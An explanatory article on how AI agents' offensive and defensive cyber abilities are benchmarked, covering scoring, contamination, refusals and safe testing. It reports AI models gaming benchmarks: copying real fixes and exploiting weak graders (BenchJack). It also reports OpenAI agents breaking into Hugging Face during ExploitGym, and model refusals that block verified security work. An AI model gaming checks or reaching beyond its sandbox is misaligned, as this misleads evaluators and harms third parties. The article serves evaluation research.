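| Repair the flaw | The one-line length check | Confirms that oversized numbers expose no memory and that ordinary captions still print | Whether the agent could attack an unrepaired copy |
| Reproduce a crash | The short file with the oversized number | Looks for a sanitizer report from the old version and none from the repaired one | Whether the exposed memory contains anything useful |
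| Break a security rule | A working attack on a website that runs capread | Replays the attack and checks whether it obtained another visitor's planted secret | Whether the agent could break a rule that has no check |

This order assumes that the flaw is planted or already fixed. If a flaw in a real project is still unfixed, even a file name could be dangerous, and a finished repair would reveal much more. Anil Madhavapeddy found with OCaml that a hint can be enough for an agent to work out an exploit.

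### Finding the file and explaining the flaw

In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) asked agents only to name the files that contained a flaw. They built 500 tasks from published vulnerabilities in 290 open-source projects. For each task, the agent received the project as it stood just before the fix, along with a general description of one type of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. It had 15 commands to read and search the files, and it could not run any code.

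The correct answer was the set of source files that the real fix changed. The score, called F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the named files that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the correct files that the agent named:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the fix changed three files and the agent names four, one of them correctly, precision is 1/4, recall is 1/3 and F1 is about 0.29. The best of the 27 models had an F1 of 0.229. On 38.4% of the tasks, no model named a correct file.

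Agents can probably do better than this with more freedom. In Anthropic's searches, they could run the program to test a guess and were not limited to 15 commands. The scoring is also imperfect, because a fix may change files that were never faulty, and an agent that finds a different flaw of the same type gets no credit.

Priyanshu and colleagues also gave the agents the repaired version of each project, where the correct answer was to name no files. Some models that were good at finding flaws still reported them after the repair. This second test means little without the first, since an agent that never reports anything would get a perfect score on it.

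In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, and had agents review each change as if it were new. Because an agent can name the correct file without understanding the flaw, they counted a report only if it explained the flaw's cause. Claude Opus 5.5 judged this by comparing the report with a reference and with the code.

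The eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong cause. A grader who checked only file names would have counted these as successes. If the same proportion held for the weakest model, its score would rise from 32.5% to about 78%, roughly what the best model scored under the stricter grading. Grading by location alone can therefore hide large differences in understanding.

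But explanations are harder to grade. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with Opus on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. The researchers examined 25 of the disagreements and sided with Opus in 21. Both judges come from Anthropic, so they may share mistakes that this comparison would not reveal.

The scores are much higher than those in the file-name test, partly because the agents had less to search. Each change affected at most 30 files, and the agents knew from the start which lines were new.

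### Reaching a chosen branch

A branch is a point where a program takes one of several paths, depending on its input. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents write an input that sends a real C or C++ program down one chosen path. A fuzzer had already found such an input for each of the 60 tasks, so the researchers knew the path was reachable, but they hid the fuzzer's input from the agents. The agent's answer is usually harmless because it only makes the program run some of its ordinary code.

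An input scores 2 points if it takes the chosen path and 1 point if it reaches the right function but takes the wrong path. An input that never reaches the function earns a fraction of a point for following part of the route to it. The partial scores help show why agents fail. Most of the difficulty was in working out what conditions the input had to meet, not in finding the relevant code.

The agents attempted the same tasks with and without feedback on how close they had come to passing. Across seven models in the same scaffold, feedback raised the average pass rate from 19.3% to 36.4%. The best model, Qwen3.8-Max, passed 50.0% without feedback and 55.0% with it. None of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results don't show what the strongest agents can do. The scaffold also made a large difference. With feedback, Qwen3.7-Max passed 30.0% of the tasks in one scaffold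 and none in another.

An agent can reach faulty code without recognising the fault. capread runs its faulty print on every file it opens, so an agent could reach that line with any ordinary photo caption. Similarly, Shi and colleagues note that fuzzers had run the flawed line in FFmpeg more than five million times without detecting the flaw.

Results from a more open version of the test support this distinction. Shi and colleagues first ran a fuzzer on each of 11 programs for 72 hours, then gave five models 12 hours to reach as much new code as they could and report any bugs they noticed. In Python, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the most new code but found no bugs, while a preview of Qwen3.8-Max reached less and found two.

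The agents found 13 confirmed bugs across six of the programs. A test designed around harmless inputs can evidently still produce harmful ones when it has no fixed target.

### Repairing planted flaws

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted new flaws in real open-source projects and had agents find and repair them. The 250 tasks cover 185 types of weakness and eight programming languages. The agent receives the project and a description of what the project does and who might attack it, but isn't told the type of flaw, where it is or how many places it affects. The agent has an hour and no internet access.

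Two automatic checks decide the score:

score = S × F

*S* is 1 if the agent's patch blocks the attacks that the researchers wrote for the planted flaw, and *F* is 1 if the program still does what it did before. Otherwise, each is 0. The researchers still have to write attacks, but these stay with the grader, and the agent submits only a patch. Because the researchers planted the flaw themselves, the attacks shouldn't work on anyone else's copy of the program.

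Repairing a flaw tests an ability that attacking it doesn't. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give the example of a file server that lets visitors read files outside the shared folder. An attacker needs to find only one request that the server mishandles, while a defender has to find them all and can't switch off downloads, because that would make the server useless.

| Model | Passed, one attempt | Passed, best of four | Average cost per attempt |
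|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

A low score on one kind of task doesn't imply a low score on another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on nearly all of SRE-Bench's binaries, but here it surprisingly repaired more than half of the planted flaws, at about a fiftieth of the cost of Opus 5.5.

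Of the 250 projects in the study, 230 were repaired by at least one of the 11 models. But the best model failed in about a third of its attempts, and a maintainer without hidden checks may not be able to tell which attempts failed. The study counts a refusal as a failure, so the scores measure how useful a model is with its safeguards on. The scores also depend on how closely the planted flaws resemble those programmers introduce by accident, which the study doesn't measure.

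### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA had already tried this approach on a larger scale. Its AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025, was a competition for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016) also required systems to exploit flaws, but only in simplified binaries. The AI Cyber Challenge used real C and Java projects and awarded points for repairs.

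Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final using the teams' code and the organisers' records. The organisers took 24 projects, including curl and Wireshark, and added 63 flaws. They wrote most of these by hand, based on old flaws, so that the language models could not have seen them in training. In 32 of the 48 scored tasks, the system had to examine a recent change, and in the other 16 it had to search the whole project. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

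The organisers based the scoring on how much of a developer's time each result would save. A repair earned 3 to 6 points, while an input that triggered the flaw earned only 1 or 2. A system could gain or lose up to 7 points for how it grouped its findings, because correct grouping saves a maintainer a lot of sorting and wrong grouping wastes time. Faster results earned more points, and repeated errors reduced the total. Theori, a security company, finished third instead of second because of that penalty.

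The systems improved a lot in one year. In the August 2024 semifinal, they found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15 (DARPA, 2024). In the final, they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The same announcement counts 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25, and neither source explains the difference.

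DARPA also put the average cost per task at $152. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this figure covers any successful submission, including a judgement on another tool's warning, so it isn't the average cost of finding a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws. One good system would have needed less, because seven teams were searching for the same flaws.

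Much of the difference between the teams' scores had little to do with finding flaws, so a low score in a test like this may not mean that an agent is bad at it. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, scored 219.4. Three systems largely stopped scoring partway through, two of them likely because Wireshark's compiled files, which took up about a terabyte, filled their disks. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer and two existing repair agents separately under good conditions, and concluded that a system using only such tools could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

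The fuzzer alone triggered 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Without that comparison, readers might credit language models with finding flaws that older tools could have found. The 22 flaws that the teams' systems found and the fuzzer missed, 15 of them in recent changes, are better evidence of what the models added.

In the semifinal, a system had to trigger a flaw before it could earn points for repairing it, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. The organisers corrected this in the final by testing each repair against the triggering inputs from all the teams.

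Automatic checks did not catch every wrong repair. Experts judged 38% and 46% of the patches from the two repair agents to be wrong, even though each patch had passed every automatic check. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but gave the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. For the two highest-scoring teams, about 16% and 21% of patches were wrong. Those systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may make fewer such mistakes, but automatic checks can still miss them.

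### Repairs that only hide the crash

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much weak checks inflate repair scores in *PATCHBENCH*. Their 213 tasks use known flaws from 32 C and C++ projects. They moved each flaw into a newer version of the project and altered the surrounding code so that an agent couldn't copy a repair it remembered from training. The agent receives the sanitizer's report and an input that triggers the flaw. It has to write the repair but doesn't have to search for the flaw.

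The researchers chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. One of the examples that led to this choice is a now-repaired flaw in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. When a function call has many arguments, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into an array, but because of one wrong number it sometimes didn't. Another part of mruby then treated an ordinary value as the array and read memory it shouldn't have.

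mruby's developers corrected the number in the compiler. The agent instead added a check at the place where the program crashed. This stopped that particular crash, but other parts of mruby that read arguments had no such check, and the compiler could still produce faulty instructions.

An agent could make a similar mistake in capread by rejecting any caption with a stated length over 100 bytes. This would block the file with a stated length of 5,000 bytes, so a test with only that file would pass the repair. But a 12-byte caption with a stated length of 50 bytes would still expose memory, and the program would reject ordinary long captions.

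Shen and colleagues therefore use a fuzzer to produce more inputs that trigger the flaw, and check that the program still handles ordinary inputs correctly. The top three agents passed more than 97% of the tasks when they only had to stop the original crash. Their pass rates fell to between 75% and 82% when the tests included the extra crash inputs, and to only about half when the tests also included the checks on ordinary inputs. Across 11 agents, testing with a single input inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average.

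The researchers selected cases in which the crash report points to the wrong place, so we should not expect the success rate of one half to hold for ordinary flaws. The cases were easier than real work in one respect, since the agent already knew that a flaw existed and had an input that triggered it.

### Reproducing a crash

An input that triggers a real flaw is more useful to an attacker than a patch for a planted flaw. In *CyberGym* (2025), the agent receives a project with a known flaw and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs the input on the versions before and after the fix. This tests whether the agent can use its understanding of the flaw to write a working input, which it can't show by naming the file or explaining the flaw.

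The best agent in the original test, run in mid-2025, succeeded on 22.0% of the tasks, a figure that is a poor guide to current models. The tests also uncovered 34 zero-days. An agent usually gets no credit for finding one, because the task is to reproduce a particular known flaw, even though a new flaw could be more valuable to a maintainer and more dangerous in an attacker's hands.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) combines the stages in a single test. Its 920 tasks come from 139 open-source projects, typically with about 613,000 lines of code each. The agent must find a vulnerability without being given a description of it, write an input that triggers it, and repair it. The grader first checks that the input triggers the vulnerability, then that the repair prevents this without breaking the developers' own tests. In a separate version, the agent starts with a known crash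 and only has to repair it.

The agents were good at repairing flaws, but many never reached that step because they couldn't find or trigger one. It makes sense that repair was easier, since the typical real fix changes seven lines in one file. A test that gives the agent a crash therefore leaves out finding and triggering the flaw, which is often the hardest part of the work.

Both benchmarks focus on memory errors in C and C++, so they miss flaws that cause no crash, such as missing permission checks. They also don't show whether a crash would give an attacker any control.

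### Checking a security rule after an attack

MobileCyBench, Zhang and colleagues' test of 13 Android apps, requires the agent to write a working exploit, but it offers a way to grade flaws that cause no crash.

The researchers wrote 495 probes, automatic checks that each test one security rule. A probe triggers if the rule no longer holds after the attack. For example, Home Assistant, an app for controlling household devices, reports the phone's location to the owner's server, which can unlock the front door when the phone arrives home. The rule is that no other app on the phone should be able to set that location.

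Up to version 2026.5.2, Home Assistant accepted location reports from any app on the phone, so a malicious app could make the server record the owner as home. The attack doesn't cause a crash, so a sanitizer would not report it. After replaying the agent's attack on a fresh copy of the system, the researchers run a probe that reads the location stored on the server. If the location has changed, the attack has broken the rule. One of the agents found this previously unreported flaw, and the probe detected the attack even though its authors had not known about the flaw.

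A triggered probe shows which rule the attack broke but not which flaw it used, because different flaws may break the same rule and one flaw may break several. To identify the flaw, the researchers replay the saved attack on two copies of the app, one with a fix and one without it. If the location changes only on the copy without the fix, the attack must have used the flaw that the fix repairs. They can do this months later, when a new fix comes out, without running the agent again. They traced the successful attacks to 19 different flaws this way.

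Most of the probes were specific to one app, but 81 were generic, such as checks that the app had not crashed and that planted secrets had not leaked. The generic probes ran only in the tests with a malicious app on the phone, and none triggered in the 80 successful runs there. Every success in the study therefore came from an app-specific probe, and with generic checks alone, all five agents would have scored zero in the malicious-app tests.

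Specific probes take about 30 hours of work for each app. They also cover only the rules somebody thought of, so an attack that triggers no probe may still have done harm. But a probe remains useful after the flaw behind it is fixed. Maintainers could run it on the attacks people send them, to see quickly whether a report is worth reading.

Models' safeguards also interfere with tests that ask for exploits. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of its runs and Opus 5 in 42.4%, even though the researchers had access that Anthropic reserves for verified security work. Opus 5's score may therefore understate what it could do for someone who got around the refusals.

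MobileCyBench uncovered 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, and CyberGym, SWE-Test and the AI Cyber Challenge also found real flaws or bugs that nobody had planted. Any test on real software can uncover such flaws, even when the intended answer is harmless. SRE-Bench largely avoids this by using programs that nobody else runs.

### Do the safer tests understate the danger?

Tests that stop short of building an attack can make two very different models look similar. In both Anthropic's tests and ExploitBench, Mythos Preview's lead over other models was much larger in building exploits than in triggering flaws. Counting only crashes would have shown a modest improvement but not the more dangerous gain in building exploits.

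The safer tests can also overstate how dangerous an agent is. Many crashes give an attacker no control, or none that gets past standard defences, so an agent that triggers twice as many flaws is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

A small, closed exploit test could show how the safer scores relate to real attacks. A few researchers would run it on old or planted flaws, on isolated machines, and keep the exploits to themselves. Other researchers could then use the safer tests as often as they liked. In the simplest model, the chance that an agent can attack a given flaw is

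P(attack) = P(find) × P(trigger, once found) × P(control, once triggered)

The safer tests estimate the first two factors, and the closed test estimates the third. Suppose an agent finds 20% of a project's flaws and can trigger half of those. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview went from triggering a flaw to running its own code in 18 of 37 cases, or 49%. At that rate, the agent could exploit about 5% of the project's flaws.

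An estimate of the last factor from one test is hard to apply to another. With defences on, Mythos Preview's success rate on V8 flaws was about five times as high in ExploitBench as in ExploitGym, which tested it under different conditions. Applying an estimate from one model to the next is even harder. Researchers who had calibrated their tests on Opus 4.6 would have expected almost no exploits from Mythos Preview. The formula also assumes that an agent works on only one flaw, but agents in ExploitGym often succeeded by switching to another.

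A closed test is still worthwhile, but researchers have to repeat it for each new model that does well on the safer tests. They can probably skip it for a model that can't trigger flaws at all, provided the model had a fair chance. A low score is not reassuring if the agent was limited to 15 commands, refused the task or ran out of disk space.

How far a test needs to go depends on the decision it supports. Maintainers who want an agent to audit their code can stop at repair tests, because they need to know whether the agent will fix flaws without breaking the program. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what an attacker could do with it, and the safer tests are not enough to determine that.

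## When can a score be trusted?

An agent's score depends partly on what its model was trained on, how many attempts it gets, how much each attempt may cost, and how the researchers count refusals. Changing one of these can change the score more than switching models.

### Flaws the model may remember

Tests are easiest to build from published flaws, because the fix already exists and often a triggering input does too. But the model's training data may have included those flaws. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of InterCode-CTF, an older set of security puzzles, that estimated one leading model's rate of leaked solutions at about 14%. In MobileCyBench, one of the 19 flaws the agents found in Android apps already had a public CVE number from 2023. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both exploited it, but their success alone doesn't show whether they worked it out or reproduced it from training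 data.

The easiest remedy is to use held-out flaws, which became public only after the model's training data ended. Anthropic did this with its 21 Windows flaws. The software and the flaws are real, but Shi and colleagues point out that this only delays the problem, since the next model's training data will probably include the same flaws. Using held-out flaws also makes models of different ages hard to compare, because an older model has to work out what a newer one may have read. Researchers can keep collecting new flaws, but each new set may be easier or harder than the last.

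Test programs stay useful for longer if they are kept private. Spence and colleagues wrote the programs for SRE-Bench themselves, so that no model could recognise the code from its training. Each program took more than 260 hours of expert work. They don't release the binaries, but they will run the test for anyone who wants a model evaluated. They also assumed that future models would read their paper, so they left out the programs' secrets and checked that a small model could recover every detail the paper does disclose from the binaries alone.

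Because of this secrecy, outsiders have to trust the team's grading. The secrecy also depends on the companies whose models are tested. When a model runs on a company's servers, the contents of the binaries pass through those servers, and the company has to keep that material out of its training data.

Zero-days are flaws in real software that a model can't have memorized, but they can't serve as a stable test. Suppose researchers run a model on an open-source project in January and it finds twelve flaws. They report the flaws, the maintainers fix them, and a second model searches the repaired version in June and finds six. The second model may be worse, or it may be better but have had only the harder flaws left to find. Running the second model on the January version wouldn't settle this, because by June the twelve flaws are public and it may have read about them. To keep the test unchanged,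 the researchers would have to leave the flaws unreported, which would leave the project's users exposed.

Zero-days still allow a fair comparison between two models if both search the same version before anyone reports the results. Private programs are better for tracking progress over several years, with zero-days as an occasional check that the skill carries over to real projects. Planted flaws and SWE-Test's chosen branches are a compromise, since the code is public but nobody has published the answers.

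### Estimating how many flaws an agent missed

Recall is the share of a project's flaws that an agent finds. Calculating it requires the total number of flaws, which nobody knows. Researchers who plant flaws know how many they added, but not how many were already there. For a real project, they can estimate the total from the overlap between two searches, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many reappear in a second.

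If the first search finds n1 flaws, the second finds n2, and m flaws appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

The reasoning is that the second search samples the project's flaws, so the share of its findings that the first search also made, m / n2, should be close to the first search's share of all flaws, n1 / N. Suppose that agent A finds 30 flaws, agent B finds 20, and 12 are the same:

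N = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Agent A's recall would then be 30 / 50, or 60%. Together the agents found 38 different flaws, so about 12 would remain.

The formula assumes that a flaw found by one agent is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is often false because the same flaws are easy for all agents. Suppose the project really has 150 flaws, but 100 of them are too hard for either agent to find. Among the other 50, A finds 30, B finds 20 and they share 12, as before. The formula again gives 50, because it estimates only the number of flaws the agents can find. A's true recall is 20%, and 112 flaws remain undiscovered.

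MobileCyBench's results show the same error in real data. GPT-5.6 Sol found 14 flaws, including all ten that Claude Opus 5 found. The formula therefore gives a total of 14 × 10 / 10 = 14 flaws, but the five agents together found 19, and Zhang and colleagues knew of 24.

The estimate can also be too high. If one agent looks mainly for memory errors and the other for missing permission checks, they will share few findings even in a project with few flaws. False positives also raise the estimate, as does failing to notice that two reports describe the same flaw. When the agents share few findings, the estimate is also unstable. With the numbers above, two shared flaws would give a total of 300 and three would give 200.

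Searchers that work in different ways, such as an agent and a fuzzer, are less likely to miss the same flaws than two language models are. When two similar agents find mostly the same flaws, their estimate of the total is best treated as a minimum, and the large overlap is not evidence that the project has few flaws left to find.

### One success in four attempts

Agents can fail at a task and then succeed at it on the next try, so researchers often allow several attempts and report pass@k. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

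pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. For an agent that succeeds once in four attempts, n = 4 and c = 1:

- pass@1 = 1 − C(3, 1) / C(4, 1) = 1 − 3/4 = 25%
- pass@2 = 1 − C(3, 2) / C(4, 2) = 1 − 3/6 = 50%
- pass@4 = 1 − C(3, 4) / C(4, 4) = 1 − 0/1 = 100%

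The last result is 100% because only three attempts failed, so any set of four attempts includes at least one success. Researchers then average the results over all the tasks.

An agent that is wrong three times out of four can therefore have a perfect pass@4. How useful that is depends on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. An attacker usually can, by running all four exploits and seeing which one gives control, but a defender may not be able to. For example, an analyst with four tools for removing a piece of malware would not know which ones left part of it behind or deleted the user's files. If the analyst picks one at random, the chance of success is only pass@1.

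Without safeguards or spending caps, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 191 of SRE-Bench's 262 binaries in all four attempts, 69 in some attempts but not others, and two in none. For the 69, the result depends on which attempt is counted. Spence and colleagues didn't test whether Astra could choose the right attempt itself, but they suggest testing this by having the agent pick one of its four answers before grading and counting only that one.

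Pass@k can't be calculated from the average success rate either. In MobileCyBench, 24.8% of single runs succeeded. If every run had the same independent chance, at least one of two runs would succeed 1 − (1 − 0.248)² = 43% of the time. The real figure was 30.8%, because the agents succeeded easily on some apps and failed every time on others. When both runs succeeded, the second also rarely revealed new flaws. In 42 of the 44 such cases where Zhang and colleagues could identify the flaws, the agent used the same ones both times.

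Running more attempts does not make up for testing on few programs. Zhang and colleagues carried out 500 runs, but on only 13 apps. When they accounted for how the result might vary with a different choice of apps, the 95% interval around the 28.8% success rate without source code ran from 14.4% to 46.2%. No agent was reliably better than the one ranked just below it. SRE-Bench has the same weakness, since its 262 binaries come from 19 programs.

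### Points without solving the task

Agents sometimes score points by exploiting a weakness in the benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the projects' history.

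Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to catch such shortcuts before anyone relies on a score. It uses a coding agent to attack benchmarks. The agent works out how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, looks for eight kinds of weakness, and then writes a program that collects as many points as possible without solving any tasks. The program must start the benchmark the official way and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

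BenchJack attacked ten popular benchmarks for programming, web browsing, desktop software and command-line work. It found 219 weaknesses and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. Some graders ran in the same environment as the agent, so the agent could change the results. Other benchmarks left the answers where the agent could get them. Some graders gave points for the right keywords or let the agent's text influence a model acting as judge.

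This shows that agents could have cheated on these benchmarks, not that the published scores came from cheating. The ten benchmarks test general computer work, so we can't tell from them how many security benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Security benchmarks are still a reason for worry because graders are software, and the agents being tested are good at finding flaws in software. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face to look for help with ExploitGym.

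Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks, by alternating attacks with fixes. On four benchmarks without fundamental design faults, the share of tasks open to cheating fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. On two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, it reached zero within three rounds, meaning that BenchJack could find no more shortcuts, though a stronger agent still might.

A simpler precaution is to submit an attack that does nothing and confirm that it gets no points. Zhang and colleagues did this for every app and type of attack in MobileCyBench, and none of these empty attacks scored. They also ignored the agents' own claims of success. An empty attack can reveal a broken grader, but it won't show whether an agent could deliberately deceive the grader.

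### Refusals in the denominator

Claude Opus 5's refusal rate of 42.4% in MobileCyBench means it refused at some point in 42 of the 99 runs with a surviving transcript. Seven of those 42 runs still succeeded, because a refusal didn't always end the run. Zhang and colleagues expect more refusals on accounts without their verified access.

The researchers scored the other 35 as failures. They could instead have dropped every run with a refusal, which would have changed the order of the models:

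| Model | Successful runs, of 100 | Runs with a refusal | Success rate without those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | none seen | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 | none seen | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 | 42 | 33% (19 of 58) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 | 24 | 25% (19 of 76) |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | none seen | 16% |

Opus 5 ranks third when refusals count as failures and first when the researchers exclude those runs. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the table shows how much a ranking can depend on a scoring rule that few readers would notice.

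Neither rate measures what Opus 5 could do without refusals. The safeguards often stopped it while it was building an exploit, so it may already have found a flaw in many of the refused runs. Without refusals, it might have succeeded in anywhere from none to all of the 35 refused runs that failed, so its rate could be anywhere from 26% to 61%.

SRE-Bench uses the opposite rule and calculates its main scores from graded answers only. Because of refusals, Astra had graded answers for 181 of the 262 binaries. Its main score is therefore 82.3%, although it solved 56.9% of the full set. If it had also solved the other 81, it would have solved 87.8% of the full set.

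The 81 missing binaries included all 64 games and all six firmware builds. When Astra ran without safeguards, it did worst on games, with an average pass@1 of about 68%, compared with about 94% on network programs, compressors and malware. Astra's 82.3% therefore excludes its weakest category, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 31.5% includes games. A fairer comparison would use only the binaries for which both models gave a gradable answer.

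The right rule depends on who will use the score. Refusals should count as failures for a maintainer choosing a model, because a refused audit finds nothing. To learn what an attacker could do by getting around the safeguards, researchers have to switch them off, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for part of SRE-Bench. Researchers who can't do that can at least publish the number of refusals, the kinds of task they affected and the score under both rules.

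### Budget, scaffold and wording

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents much larger token budgets than usual. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AISI allowed 50 million per attempt. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Models from November 2025 kept improving with larger budgets, while older models improved less.

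Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of between five and six points for each of about 4.6 doublings. A test with the smaller budget could make a dangerous model look harmless, but each further gain of five to six points requires doubling the budget again.

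Irregular suggests using the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, to decide what budget to stop at. This cost should fall at first as the budget grows, then rise once most of the extra money goes to agents that are stuck. The measure is useful for one model on one set of tasks but can mislead in comparisons. On SRE-Bench's graded binaries, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about $65 per full solution and Sol about $135, but DeepSeek solved only two binaries and Sol solved 80.

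Scores also depend heavily on the developer's effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Without safeguards, Astra's pass@1 on SRE-Bench was 52.3% on the lowest setting and 88.0% on the highest.

The scaffold also affects the score, and a model does not always do best in its own developer's scaffold. On SWE-Test's tasks with feedback, Kimi-K2.6 passed 35.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, but only 16.7% in its own developer's. The instructions matter too. When Spence and colleagues added one sentence explaining how they would grade the malware task, Opus 5.5's pass@1 on the whole benchmark rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. Some of its earlier failures had evidently come from misunderstanding the task.

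A score is hard to interpret without knowing the agent's token budget, effort setting, scaffold and instructions. Researchers can show whether the budget was large enough by plotting success against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score understates what the agent can do.

### Task length in human time

Scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly, because 50% on one may be harder to reach than 80% on another. One possible common unit is the time a human expert would need for the same task. AISI assigns this time to each task in a private set of security exercises, then estimates the task length at which a model's success rate is 80%, which it calls the model's 80% time horizon. If a model solved 95% of ten-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks, its 80% time horizon would be one hour.

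AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a horizon of 16 minutes when it could use 2.5 million tokens per task. To track progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models at each time:

H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t / d)

Here t is the time in months and d is the horizon's doubling time in months. In November 2025, AISI estimated d at 8 months, which means the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year. This second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

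Another group, Lyptus Research, tested models with the help of ten professional security experts and found that their time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimated horizons of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at a 50% success rate. These can't be compared directly with AISI's 16 minutes for an older model, because AISI required a higher success rate, which shortens the horizon. The doubling times are easier to compare, and their rough agreement makes rapid growth more credible. But both groups measure horizons by how long tasks take humans, so errors in those times could affect both results.

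The human times are one source of error. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. Agents also find some tasks hard that people finish quickly, and find others easy that take people a long time.

The bigger problem is that the test is too easy for the best models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, so AISI couldn't find a task length at which their success rate fell to 80%. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all. Keeping the limit allows AISI to compare models but understates what they can do. It may also understate how fast they are improving, because newer models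 gain the most from a larger token budget.

AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent has to break into. It spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. That result excludes any runs that were not completed, which raises the same problem as the missing binaries in SRE-Bench. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives its time as just over five hours, presumably for the fastest run. Reporting the best result instead of a typical one can therefore change a figure threefold.

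AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. A larger budget, a better scaffold or human help could indeed improve them. But the same models might do worse on a correctly configured network with people watching it. This network had no security staff to notice the intrusion, and Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

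## How do researchers keep a test from harming real systems and people?

It is safest to test an agent on software copied to machines that nobody else depends on. Capread's licence allows this, so an agent can attack a private copy as often as the researcher likes. But the licence doesn't give the researcher the right to enter the computer of anyone whose website runs the same code on visitors' photographs, or to read those visitors' data. It also doesn't mean that capread's maintainers have agreed to take part in an experiment.

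### What the law allows

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation, or to damage one deliberately with malicious code. Under a Justice Department policy in place since May 2022, federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as testing done solely to investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security or safety. The policy doesn't change the statute or bind state prosecutors, and the owner of the computer can still sue.

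The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly access a program or data on a computer without permission. It also covers impairing a computer through an act the person knows is unauthorised, even if the damage was reckless rather than intended. As enacted, the Act has no defence for good-faith security research, so a researcher in Britain needs the owner's permission to test a live service.

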